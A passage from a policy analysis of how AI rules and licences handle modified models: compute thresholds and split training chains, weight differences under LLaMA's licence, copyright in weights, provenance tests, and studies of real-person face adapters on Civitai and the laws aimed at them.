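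This wording avoids a weakness in SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning apparently counted only if the starting model was already covered, so a developer could have trained a model with just under 10^26 operations and then kept fine-tuning it without the model becoming covered.

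SB 1047 had the more careful text for models that were already covered. It defined "covered model derivatives" to include unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer's duty of care extended to these derivatives, so a chain of modifiers would not have escaped the bill. However, developers of open-weight models would have had to answer for what strangers did with their models.

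Doubling every figure in the chain makes it possible to compare the texts. The original model then takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, each firm adds 1.8 × 10^25, and the total for the final model is 1.14 × 10^26.

| Text | Three unrelated firms | One downstream firm using contractors | The original developer using contractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines | No new provider, if the original's compute is known | A new provider with systemic-risk duties | The same model, so its existing duties continue |
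| SB 53 | Nobody is covered | Not covered, because its own share is 5.4 × 10^25 | Covered, because its total passes 10^26 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Not covered | Apparently not covered, because the starting model was below 10^26 |

The entry for SB 53 and the original developer relies on the law applying to anyone who "initiated" the training. SB 53 does not mention contractors as directly as the Commission does with "on behalf of the provider", but a court would be unlikely to let a company avoid the law by paying someone else to run the training.

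New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, with a minimum cost of $100 million. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This clause would have missed cheap distillation, since $5 million pays for more than a thousand of the passes in the earlier example. But it is the only clause in these state texts that bases a distilled model's status on its teacher's. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it close to SB 53. SB 53 has no distillation clause, so the amendments may have removed New York's.

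President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. The order itself doesn't cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act; only Congress or a court could do that. Trump had already revoked the federal compute threshold, a reporting duty at 10^26 operations in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, so an override would remove the American thresholds described here without necessarily replacing them.

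### Ways to get more from less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* mainly with the Biden order in mind, but the four techniques they describe matter for any threshold. The table compares their proposed remedies with what the Commission adopted later in 2025.

| Technique | Their estimate of the effect | Their remedy | EU guidelines |
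| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extensive fine-tuning | A detectable general improvement from about 14.4% more compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | Providers count all of it; other modifiers are normally exempt up to a third |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute | Allow for a saving of up to 10 times | Count the training of reused weights, but not a teacher's |
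| Expanding a model (enlarging a trained model and training it further) | 20% to 76% less compute | Allow for that saving | Count both stages, with no adjustment |
| Spending more compute on each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | Take this compute into account | Not counted, except when the answers become private training data |

The 15% figure comes from data in the 2022 *Chinchilla* study, in which a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.15. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a 2% improvement to be confident that it is real. That requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. By the same formula, the Commission's one third would reduce error by about 4%, and the three-firm chain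 by about 9%. The chain is therefore well beyond what either they or the Commission would call a trivial change.

The proposal would count fine-tuning that passes 15% "in one instance or in the aggregate", which would catch the doubled chain if "aggregate" includes work by different firms. The first firm's 30% is already twice the trigger, and the third firm would take the total over 10^26. But the proposal doesn't settle who would then owe the duties, or how the third firm would learn what the other two had done.

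They decided against counting every instance of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024. A 15% trigger would exempt nearly all of these. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, reaching that trigger would cost about $15 million, which only large organisations can afford.

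The formula's weakness is that it describes general extra training. Pistillo and Villalobos mention one method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, and the mathematics gains from very small adapters are another example. Any percentage threshold, whether 15% or a third, is therefore a reasonable way to identify disguised retraining but a poor way to identify a dangerous narrow skill.

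The remedies for the other techniques look harder to apply. Distilled models vary a great deal in how much compute they save. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation gives a tenfold saving across a broad range of abilities. Multiplying every distilled model's compute by ten would put a model that used as much compute as Olmo 3 just over the European threshold, which seems excessive for a model that cost a few million dollars to train.

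The range for expansion is also too wide for a single correction. An expanded model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to a model trained from scratch with 10^25 FLOP at the low end of the range and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the high end. The EU rule, which counts both stages without adjustment, is cruder, but providers can follow it.

Developers can't count the compute used to generate answers in a training total, because it varies between users and the customer often decides how much to use after the model is released. This is an argument for testing models with plenty of compute, which evaluators can do, rather than for changing the threshold.

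### Capability tests and the choice to spare small modifiers

The Commission's best reply to this is that 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption. The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, however much compute it took. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It doesn't need to prove that anybody tried to avoid the rules, and splitting the training doesn't prevent designation.

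However, designation is slower than a threshold, because duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. A provider that crosses 10^25 FLOP has them as soon as it does so. The Commission also has to learn of the model before it can designate it, but modifiers who are not providers have no duty to notify it, and the AI Office's first requests for information went to providers.

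The chain raises a further problem, because designation puts duties on a provider and the third firm isn't one under the indicative test. The Commission would probably have to find that the third firm's own modification changed the model significantly, even though it stayed below the one-third threshold. It could do this because the threshold is only indicative. The guidelines are also not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could reject the finding or not use the fraction at all.

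The capability standard also changes over time, which weakens the case against the chain. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. A total of 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP therefore becomes a weaker indicator each year of whether a model is near the frontier. Missing the chain does little harm if it produces a model that is ordinary by current standards, and a frontier model can be regulated by routes other than the compute count.

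Much of the gap is deliberate. The Commission chose the one-third figure so that most people who adapt a model would have no duties as providers, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. But it hardly had in mind the firms in the chain, which each spend about $21 million at the price of Olmo 3's main run. A company with that budget could keep records and send a notification without much trouble, and small modifiers do not need an allowance that large. The Commission describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking and expects to revise it as modifications grow.

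An adapter that costs a few hundred dollars to train does not noticeably increase any of these totals. The rules intend this for ordinary customisation. If an adapter weakens a model's safeguards, the European rules for general-purpose models normally leave the duty with the original provider, who must assess and reduce systemic risks for as long as the model is in use. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can refuse or withdraw the modification, but one that has published the weights can only improve its next release.

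## Model licences: what the texts cover and how they were tested

A developer cannot take back weights it has published, but it can attach a licence that sets the terms on which others may use, change and share them. Distributing models in parts became an issue for licences before it did for regulation. In spring 2023 several groups wanted to share models they had built from Meta's LLaMA. Most developers understood LLaMA's licence as not allowing them to pass on its weights, so the groups published the differences between their weights and LLaMA's instead.

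### LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave access to researchers who asked for it and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later somebody posted a download link for the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, summarises a letter in which the two US senators complained that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal.

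About ten days after the leak, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford announced *Alpaca*, a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They released the recipe and the 52,000 training examples immediately, but held back the weights and asked Meta for guidance. They banned commercial use, partly because LLaMA's licence did and they "necessarily inherit this decision", and partly because OpenAI, whose model had written the examples, prohibited using its output to develop competing models.

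Anyone who had LLaMA could already follow the recipe, which took three hours on eight chips. Taori and colleagues thought that releasing the weights would add little risk once the recipe was public. On 13 April the team uploaded a weight difference, Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023), under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use.

LMSYS, another research group, had done the same on 30 March with Vicuna, a chat assistant fine-tuned from LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared. In its FastChat software project, the group gives the reason as "to comply with the LLaMA model license". Recipients first had to get the original LLaMA weights and convert them to a standard file format. A script then downloaded the weight difference, added it to the base weights number by number, and saved the result as an ordinary model. This took about 30 gigabytes of memory for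 the 7-billion-weight version and 60 for the 13-billion one.

CarperAI then trained Vicuna further with reinforcement learning, using existing datasets of human preferences, and released the result as StableVicuna. European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* quotes the instructions, which tell users to add the released file to the original LLaMA, not to Vicuna. This one file therefore contained both Vicuna's changes to LLaMA and CarperAI's later changes, and users needed nothing from Vicuna's developers.

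Releasing weight differences soon became common practice. In *Does this violate the LLaMA model license?*, the Hugging Face user Cornmonster noted that developers usually released LLaMA-based models as weight differences to comply with the licence, and asked whether a developer that apparently had not done so was breaking it. The developer thanked Cornmonster and replied that it had changed the weights, apparently in response to the question.

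Meta sent takedown requests, but the best-documented one concerned copies of LLaMA itself. On 20 March 2023 Meta (2023) complained to GitHub about llama-dl, a repository it accused of hosting the model or helping people to download it. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in its network of copies. The notice does not mention weight differences, and Vicuna's appeared ten days later, so it is not evidence that Meta objected to them.

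GitHub's compliance is also weak evidence that the complaint was legally correct. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a website that removes material on request avoids liability for its users' copying. According to GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy*, a single infringement claim can bring damages of up to $150,000, so a host has good reason to take a file down without deciding who would win in court.

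### What the weight differences achieved

The published weight differences did not contain Meta's own weights. If the licence's main prohibition was on passing on LLaMA's weights, the publishers respected it. The difference alone could not be run as a model, and LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warns that the file "cannot be used directly".

They did much less to control who ended up with Vicuna. Adding the weight differences works equally well with a copy of LLaMA that Meta approved and a copy from 4chan, and the script could not distinguish them. The leaked weights were circulating widely by then, and anyone who had them could complete the model with a download and a few minutes of arithmetic.

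It is also doubtful that publishing only a weight difference took the file outside the licence. LMSYS made the difference from LLaMA's weights, and nobody can use it without them, so it would be natural to call it a derivative, which would still have needed Meta's permission to publish. All three makers kept non-commercial terms on their files, as though the licence covered them, and they seem to have been trying to comply with an awkward licence rather than escape it.

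In June 2023, LMSYS published version 1.3 of Vicuna as complete weights, although it was still built on the first LLaMA. FastChat records the change without explaining it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Vicuna* notes that the group still told users to follow LLaMA's licence. The group therefore treated a weight difference as necessary in March but not in June. Caution, and perhaps a guess at how Meta would react, probably explains the practice better than any settled view of the licence. No court seems to have ruled on whether the practice worked.

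### How later licences define a derivative

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) allows redistribution, so nobody needs a weight difference to share a model based on Llama 3.2. The licence covers the "Llama Materials" and "any derivative works thereof", but does not define derivative works. Anyone who distributes either must include a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama". If somebody uses Llama or its outputs to train or improve another AI model and distributes that model, its name must begin with "Llama". This rule applies to distilled models, but it is unclear whether the other terms, such as the acceptable use policy, do too.

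Meta loosened the Llama licence in July 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a redline by Mitchell, shows that Meta dropped a ban on using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. The duty to pass on the licence also changed, from covering products that "use" Llama to covering products that "contain" it. An adapter uses Llama but contains none of its weights, so under the newer wording the duty applies to a company that sells an adapter on its own only if the adapter falls under "derivative works", a phrase the licence does not define.

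Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, are less ambiguous. "Model Derivatives" include all modifications to Gemma, all works based on it, and any model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The definition lists distillation and training on synthetic data as examples. Outputs are not Model Derivatives.

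Because of the phrase about purpose, a company that trains a small model on Gemma's answers so that it behaves like Gemma has made a derivative, but one that trains a chemistry-tutoring model on practice questions written by Gemma probably hasn't. Proving which case applies would mean finding out what the developer was trying to do.

OpenRAIL is a family of licences that allow free sharing but forbid a list of harmful uses. The version released with early Stable Diffusion image models predates Gemma's terms and defines derivatives in nearly the same way, including models trained on the original model's outputs to imitate it. The results for each form of delivery are therefore the same as for Gemma.

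Stability AI's Community License of July 2024 is the only one of these texts to name adapters. It defines "Derivative Works" to include "fine tune" and "low-rank adaptation" models derived from the company's models or their outputs, whatever the purpose. It also forbids using those models or outputs to create or improve any other "foundational generative AI model".

Stability AI's licensing page, *Select a license*, adds that LoRAs and fine-tunes "are not 'foundational models'". This means only that making a LoRA does not break the ban on building rival models. The LoRA is still a derivative work, so its maker has to pass on the licence, and a business with more than $1 million in yearly revenue needs a paid licence. The page also says that a model retrained from scratch isn't foundational unless it has a new architecture. This is a strange place to draw the line, because a competitor could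 use an existing architecture to train a rival on Stability's images. The licence doesn't mention architecture, and a court would start from the licence.

| What somebody distributes | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 1 to 3 and OpenRAIL | Stability AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter | Probably covered, but "derivative works" is undefined | Covered as a modification | Covered by name |
| Weight difference | Probably covered, for the same reason | Covered as a modification or a work based on the model | Probably covered as a modification |
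| Distilled model | Naming duty | Covered if the aim was to imitate the model | Covered |
| Recipe | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The gap in the recipe row is smaller than it looks. Someone who follows a recipe that begins with "download Gemma" gets Gemma under Google's terms, and the resulting model is a derivative. The same applies to an adapter or a weight difference. A base model's licence therefore has some force over any form of delivery that needs the base model, but none over a recipe for training from scratch and very little over a file of the model's answers.

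The texts also differ on what the user must delete when the developer ends the licence because of a breach. Google and Stability AI require the user to delete the model and all derivatives. Meta's termination clause requires the user to delete the Llama Materials but does not mention derivatives, which belong to whoever made them under another clause. The maker of an adapter could apparently keep the file, though it would be useless without Llama.

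Developers don't seem to be moving towards tighter clauses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced in April that the new models use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports the same licence for a 30-billion-weight model that Meta released in August. Under Apache 2.0, works that "remain separable" from the original are not derivatives, so an adapter in its own file may not be one. This matters little, because the licence doesn't restrict use. Its main conditions are that people who share copies include the licence and keep the notices.

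Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The K2 licence, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), only required very large businesses to display the model's name. The K3 licence of July 2026 requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months to make a separate agreement before using K3 or "its derivative works" commercially. These companies can be found and billed, so splitting the model into parts would do little to help them avoid the terms.

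### Who a licence binds

The drafter can make these definitions almost as wide as they like, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

Meta's licence takes effect when somebody clicks "I Accept" or uses any part of the model. Google's takes effect through use alone, and it defines Gemma as the listed models "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", which is meant to cover copies from mirrors and strangers. Courts generally ask whether a person had reasonable notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement, so this definition cannot bind someone who never saw the licence.

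A developer who accepts Google's terms, fine-tunes Gemma and uploads the result without mentioning the terms has broken the contract. It requires every distributor to pass on the terms and to include the use restrictions in any agreement with the next user. A student who downloads the upload has probably not agreed to anything. Google can act against the developer, but to act against the student it needs a right that holds against everybody, and the obvious candidate is copyright.

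Distillation widens the gap. If the developer publishes a million of Gemma's answers, that file is not a derivative, and Google claims no rights in it. But if a second company trains a model on the file in order to imitate Gemma, that model is a "Model Derivative" by Google's definition, even if the company never used Gemma. Google would have to argue that the company accepted the terms by using the model it had trained itself.

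The developer of a closed model is in a stronger position at the first step, since customers have to open an account. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that these customers hold only a licence to use the outputs on stated conditions, unlike someone who buys a product and takes it apart at home. This is a good argument against a customer who signed up, but it doesn't apply to a third party who finds the outputs in a public dataset.

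Unlike a licence, a statute binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. A regulator could therefore borrow the definition of a derivative in Gemma's licence and apply it to far more people than Google can.

### Whether copyright protects weights

It is still unsettled whether model weights are protected by copyright. If they are, anyone who copied LLaMA's weights from 4chan without permission infringed copyright, even if they never accepted the licence. If they aren't, the licence was only a contract with the researchers who signed it. Meta hedged on this point in its notice to GitHub, claiming to be the "copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights". The European Open Source AI Index describes the copyright status of the first LLaMA as unclear.

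The case against copyright protection for model weights starts from authorship. American copyright requires a human author and some creativity; effort or expense alone is not enough. Nobody at Meta chose any of the 65 billion numbers in its model. A program adjusted them step by step to reduce an error score, so they serve a function rather than express anything. Copyright also doesn't cover methods or facts, and a table of numbers used to make predictions looks a lot like part of a method.

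A developer could claim copyright in weights because people wrote the training code, chose and filtered the data, and decided on the architecture and the fine-tuning examples. Software companies can claim copyright in object code, although a compiler produced it, because it translates what a programmer wrote. A developer could argue that weights are derived from the data and the code in the same way. That argument seems weaker, because a compiler translates a program that someone wrote, while training finds values that no one had in mind. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples that a person wrote by hand might be a stronger case for copyright than the original training.

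Even a ruling that copyright protects model weights would not settle whether it covers adapters, weight differences and distilled models. In American law, a derivative work normally has to incorporate some of the original's protected expression. A copy of Vicuna's complete weights plainly incorporates most of LLaMA. An adapter contains no LLaMA weights, and a weight difference contains only the results of subtracting them. A distilled model is even further from the original, since it was trained on text and may have a different architecture. So the further a licence's derivative clause reaches beyond plain copying, the more it depends on contract, and the fewer people it binds.

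Model developers can still get derivatives removed by sending a legal notice, without any court ruling. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that Meta sent a notice to an open-source project over derivatives of Llama, and that the project removed them from every repository it controlled. A small project has little reason to spend money testing whether Meta's claim was correct.

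### Licence terms along the chain

Since a contract reaches the next user only if somebody passes it on, it matters how often people do. They mostly don't.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about 2 million models on Hugging Face and how licences changed between models and their derivatives. Licences tended to change from commercial and restrictive ones to permissive ones, and to copyleft ones, which require derivatives to keep the same terms. The researchers found an order of the licences that matched 84% of changes. Of the eight at the restrictive end, seven were Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL licences, which have the widest derivative clauses. The researchers think that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement.

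*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) followed licences through to the software built on the models. The table gives the share of software repositories that kept the licence type of the model they used.

| Type of licence on the model | Share of repositories that kept it |
| --- | --- |
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% |
| Licences written for machine learning | 0.4% |

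A changed licence label does not always mean a breach. As far as Meta is concerned, the maker of a Llama adapter owns it, and may reasonably label it with a permissive licence while Llama's terms continue to apply to the base model. Gemma's terms likewise let people add their own conditions to their modifications if those conditions don't conflict with Gemma's. A permissive label is much harder to defend on complete merged weights.

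Carelessness probably explains much of the loss. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also found that model descriptions get shorter with each generation and are more often written automatically. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model from a script may never have looked at the licence field.

People often neglect even the light conditions of permissive licences, which ask for little more than a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, 2026) audited 124,278 chains that run from a dataset to a model to an application. It found that 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and the copyright notice. Of the applications built on models with proper notices, 5.75% preserved them. Jewitt points out that people who skip the conditions may fall outside the licence, which leaves them with no permission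 at all.

This is a problem for any rule that relies on labels travelling with files. If 96% of publishers omit a text that they could copy in a minute, a duty to attach a model's compute total or a list of the models it was built from would need stronger enforcement than a licence. Without those labels, for example, the last firm in the chain of three that each add some training to the same model could not see the chain.

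### Proving where a model came from

Without labels, the developer has to show that a suspect model derives from its own. This sometimes requires no specialised test. An adapter or weight difference works properly only with its own base model, so anyone who has one can try it on the candidate base models. Splitting a modified model into parts therefore makes its origin easier to prove. If a company publishes complete weights, an investigator can compare them directly with the original.

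A model that runs on somebody else's server is harder to test, because an outsider sees only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method for this situation. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned model and its parent choose the same words more often than unrelated models do. Unrelated models also agree on easy text, so no fixed level of agreement would prove that one model was derived from another. The tester therefore measures how often the supposed parent agrees with each of a set of unrelated control models, and checks whether the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than the closest control does.

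In an invented example, a suspect model and its supposed parent choose the same next word on 620 of 1,000 prompts, while the closest control matches the parent on 540. The gap is 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.2, so chance alone would rarely produce it, even after a correction for comparing several controls. If the suspect's owner trains it further and the matches fall to 560, the gap is 2 points, less than one standard error, and the test is inconclusive. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error would shrink to 0.7 and the 2-point gap would be detectable again. More prompts can therefore make up for further training, until the suspect agrees with its parent no more often than an unrelated model does.

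The test was run on collections of more than 600 real models with up to 4 billion weights. It found 80% to 90% of the true descendants, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were true descendants. That is accurate enough to decide whom to investigate but not to punish anyone, because 5% to 10% of accusations would be false. That share would be higher in a population where true descendants were rarer.

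The choice of controls can also mislead. Larger models trained on the same data with different seeds become more alike late in training, so a model rebuilt independently from a public recipe might look like a child if none of the controls shared its data. A distilled student may also look like a child, because it learned to give its teacher's answers. This hardly matters under Gemma's terms, which treat both fine-tuned copies and distilled students as derivatives. Llama's terms set different duties for the two, and a test based on answers alone may not be able to tell them apart.

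Heavy further training is the hardest case. In March 2026, for example, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without saying that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Cursor's estimate that Kimi accounted for roughly a quarter of the total training compute. By that estimate, Cursor added about three times the compute used to train Kimi, far more than the one third at which the European guidelines normally treat a modifier as a provider.

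Identifying the parent model did not require statistics. According to eWeek, users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. Moonshot did not complain of a breach. In a statement that Willison quotes, it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting firm Fireworks. If the references had been removed, identification would have depended on whether any excess agreement with Kimi had survived that much training.

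## Image adapters on sharing platforms, and rules on outputs

Cursor is a company, so Moonshot could find out who had modified its model. Most people who modify image models are hobbyists who publish small files under a username. An image model turns a written description into a picture, and anyone can download good ones such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. An adapter can teach one of these models a drawing style, a kind of building or a particular person's face. Some people use face adapters to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Someone who publishes such an adapter has not published a picture or a complete model, so a rule against either may not apply.

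### How many adapters copy real people

The most detailed count comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counts the models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. (Such sites, and the studies of them, call an adapter a model.) By the end of 2024 the tag covered 34,439 models, 80% of them adapters. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each, although the hundred most popular models accounted for nearly a tenth of the total.

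Of the hundred most popular models, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. Most of these people were actors or musicians. But more than 1,000 models in the full list had a tag linking their subject to Instagram, and one of those subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers. Some uploaders said they had needed only 20 photographs to train a model, and according to one guide, training took 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Of the 2,804 uploaders, one had uploaded 975 of the models, while half had uploaded only one.

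The team then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. They left out those with few downloads and judged the remaining 15,349 by their names and descriptions.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion models checked | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Share that copy a real person | 0.3% | 11% |
| Flux models checked | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Share that copy a real person | 14% | 35% |

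Of the models that copied a real person's likeness, 96% depicted women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by that December 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai copied a real person.

The study doesn't show what people did with the files. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how realistic the results were or how often users made sexual ones. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai already banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid more explicit tags. The count also depends on uploaders tagging accurately and misses anything people shared privately.

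Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar number with a different marker, Civitai's own "person of interest" flag. They found 33,804 adapters that copied real people, 15% of all the adapters on the site. The agreement is partly luck, because Hawkins and colleagues also counted complete models, though these made up only 4% of everything Wagner and Cetinic found on Civitai.

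People without the skill to train an adapter could pay for one. Civitai let users post "bounties", paid requests that others competed to fulfil. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from the feature's first 14 months. Most asked for tools such as adapters rather than finished pictures, and 323 asked for a real person's likeness. Requesters awarded payment in 84% of all bounties.

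The widest survey so far, by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) in *Monet*, covers eight platforms up to May 2026. It found 23,947 models advertised for purposes that at least one of the platforms bans or restricts, and 22,806 of those were adapters. A rule that covered only complete models would have missed 95% of them. The total counts copies on different sites separately, and the definition is broad. Of the models counted, 38% were meant to imitate protected characters or other intellectual property, and only 935 were meant to copy real people. But the search relied on keywords and descriptions, so it missed models whose makers hid what they were for.

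### Payment companies and the platform bans

Until 2025 Civitai's own rule applied to finished images. According to Hawkins and colleagues, it banned suggestive images of real people but didn't clearly ban models that could produce them. An uploader could therefore publish an adapter for almost any celebrity as long as the sample images weren't suggestive.

Payment companies pushed Civitai to change this. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on the likenesses of real people and made that material harder to find. Civitai lost its card processor anyway, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* gives 23 May 2025 as the date when card payments would stop. That month Civitai banned all models of real people. According to 404 Media's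 *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company cited new laws in the United States and Europe as well as the payment companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind such images, dates the ban to April, probably because Civitai first tightened its rules then. The rival site Tensor.Art made a similar decision in July, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

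A payment company can act faster than a regulator because it relies on its contract with the site. It can withdraw its service over an adapter without deciding whether the adapter is an image, a model or a system. But it has no duty to hear the people affected, and its pressure has also led to the removal of lawful adult material. It has little influence over a site that charges nothing.

Some people still pay in ways that payment companies could stop. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models on three platforms to what looked like a single commission business, which displayed 914 completed orders. Most of those models were for generating pornography or fictional characters.

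### What happened to the deleted files

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had organised to save copies, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under generic names. A separate website, which did not store the adapters, matched each one with its original description. Hugging Face's moderators therefore saw the adapters without the descriptions that explained them.

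Hugging Face's policy was also open to two readings. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented" and think it probably covers these models. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. The disagreement is about whether an adapter that can draw a person already represents that person, which a platform could settle with one sentence in its policy.

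One archive of models copied from other sites has become especially important. Wang and colleagues found 8,318 entries there, including 997 that Civitai had removed, which are 12% of the archive's entries in the survey and 4% of the whole survey. *Monet* also describes a sudden migration, because most of the archive's additions for April 2025 arrived on the 24th, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. That timing is weak evidence that thousands of uploaders moved, since one bulk import by the archive's operators would look the same. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a forum where people share sexual deepfakes, found that 98.7% of the forum's links to sexual models led to a single archive of removed models.

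The ban nevertheless seems to have made these files harder to find. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) read 282,154 forum comments from June to November 2025 and found 156 adapters aimed at 141 female celebrities. By comparison, Civitai had received almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024 alone. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only one forum and members also moved to private messaging and temporary file hosts, which the team could not count. Medeiros and colleagues treat Civitai's policy as proof that a host can act effectively.

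Nobody has a good figure for what remains. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 results from a search of Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026, but some search words were so ordinary that many results must be harmless.

The copying is more concentrated than these totals suggest. Wang and colleagues found that 424 accounts had uploaded all 3,820 Hugging Face files they traced from the archive, and two collections held the same 9,982 files. Exact copies are easy to recognise by their hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, so Wang and colleagues propose that platforms share the hashes of models they remove. This would help platforms catch most re-uploads of unchanged files, but not a new adapter of the same person.

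### Why rules on images and systems can miss the adapter

A law against harmful images applies once an image exists. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A woman who finds an adapter of her face on a sharing site has no image to report. If she waits until one appears, she can have it removed, but hundreds of people may already have the adapter, and each can use it to make any number of images.

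Britain had the same gap for almost five months. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* made it an offence from 6 February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. Supplying the tool became a separate offence only on 29 June. In between, a prosecutor would have had to show that the supplier had knowingly helped create images, which is difficult when the supplier and the user have never spoken.

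A law on AI systems can also miss adapters, because an adapter alone is probably not a system. The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, the usable product built around it, and its preamble says that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". An adapter is even further from being a system, because it needs a base model as well as software. Civitai used to generate images for paying users on its website and also offer adapters as downloadable files. A rule on systems covers the image service but probably not the downloads, even though the same adapter may be available through both.

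### Laws written to reach the tool

Four recent laws try to reach the tool.

| Law | What it covers | Test | Who is liable | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK offence on child sexual abuse image generators | Any "thing", including electronic information | Somebody made or adapted it for creating such images, or for helping to | Makers, suppliers and possessors | Not in force in late August 2026 |
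| UK offence on intimate image generators | The same | A reasonable person would think that the accused made or supplied it for that use | Makers and suppliers | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Algorithms, software, tools and services | Its "primary purpose or function" is producing a person's likeness or voice without permission | Anyone who makes it available, in a civil lawsuit | In force since July 2024 |
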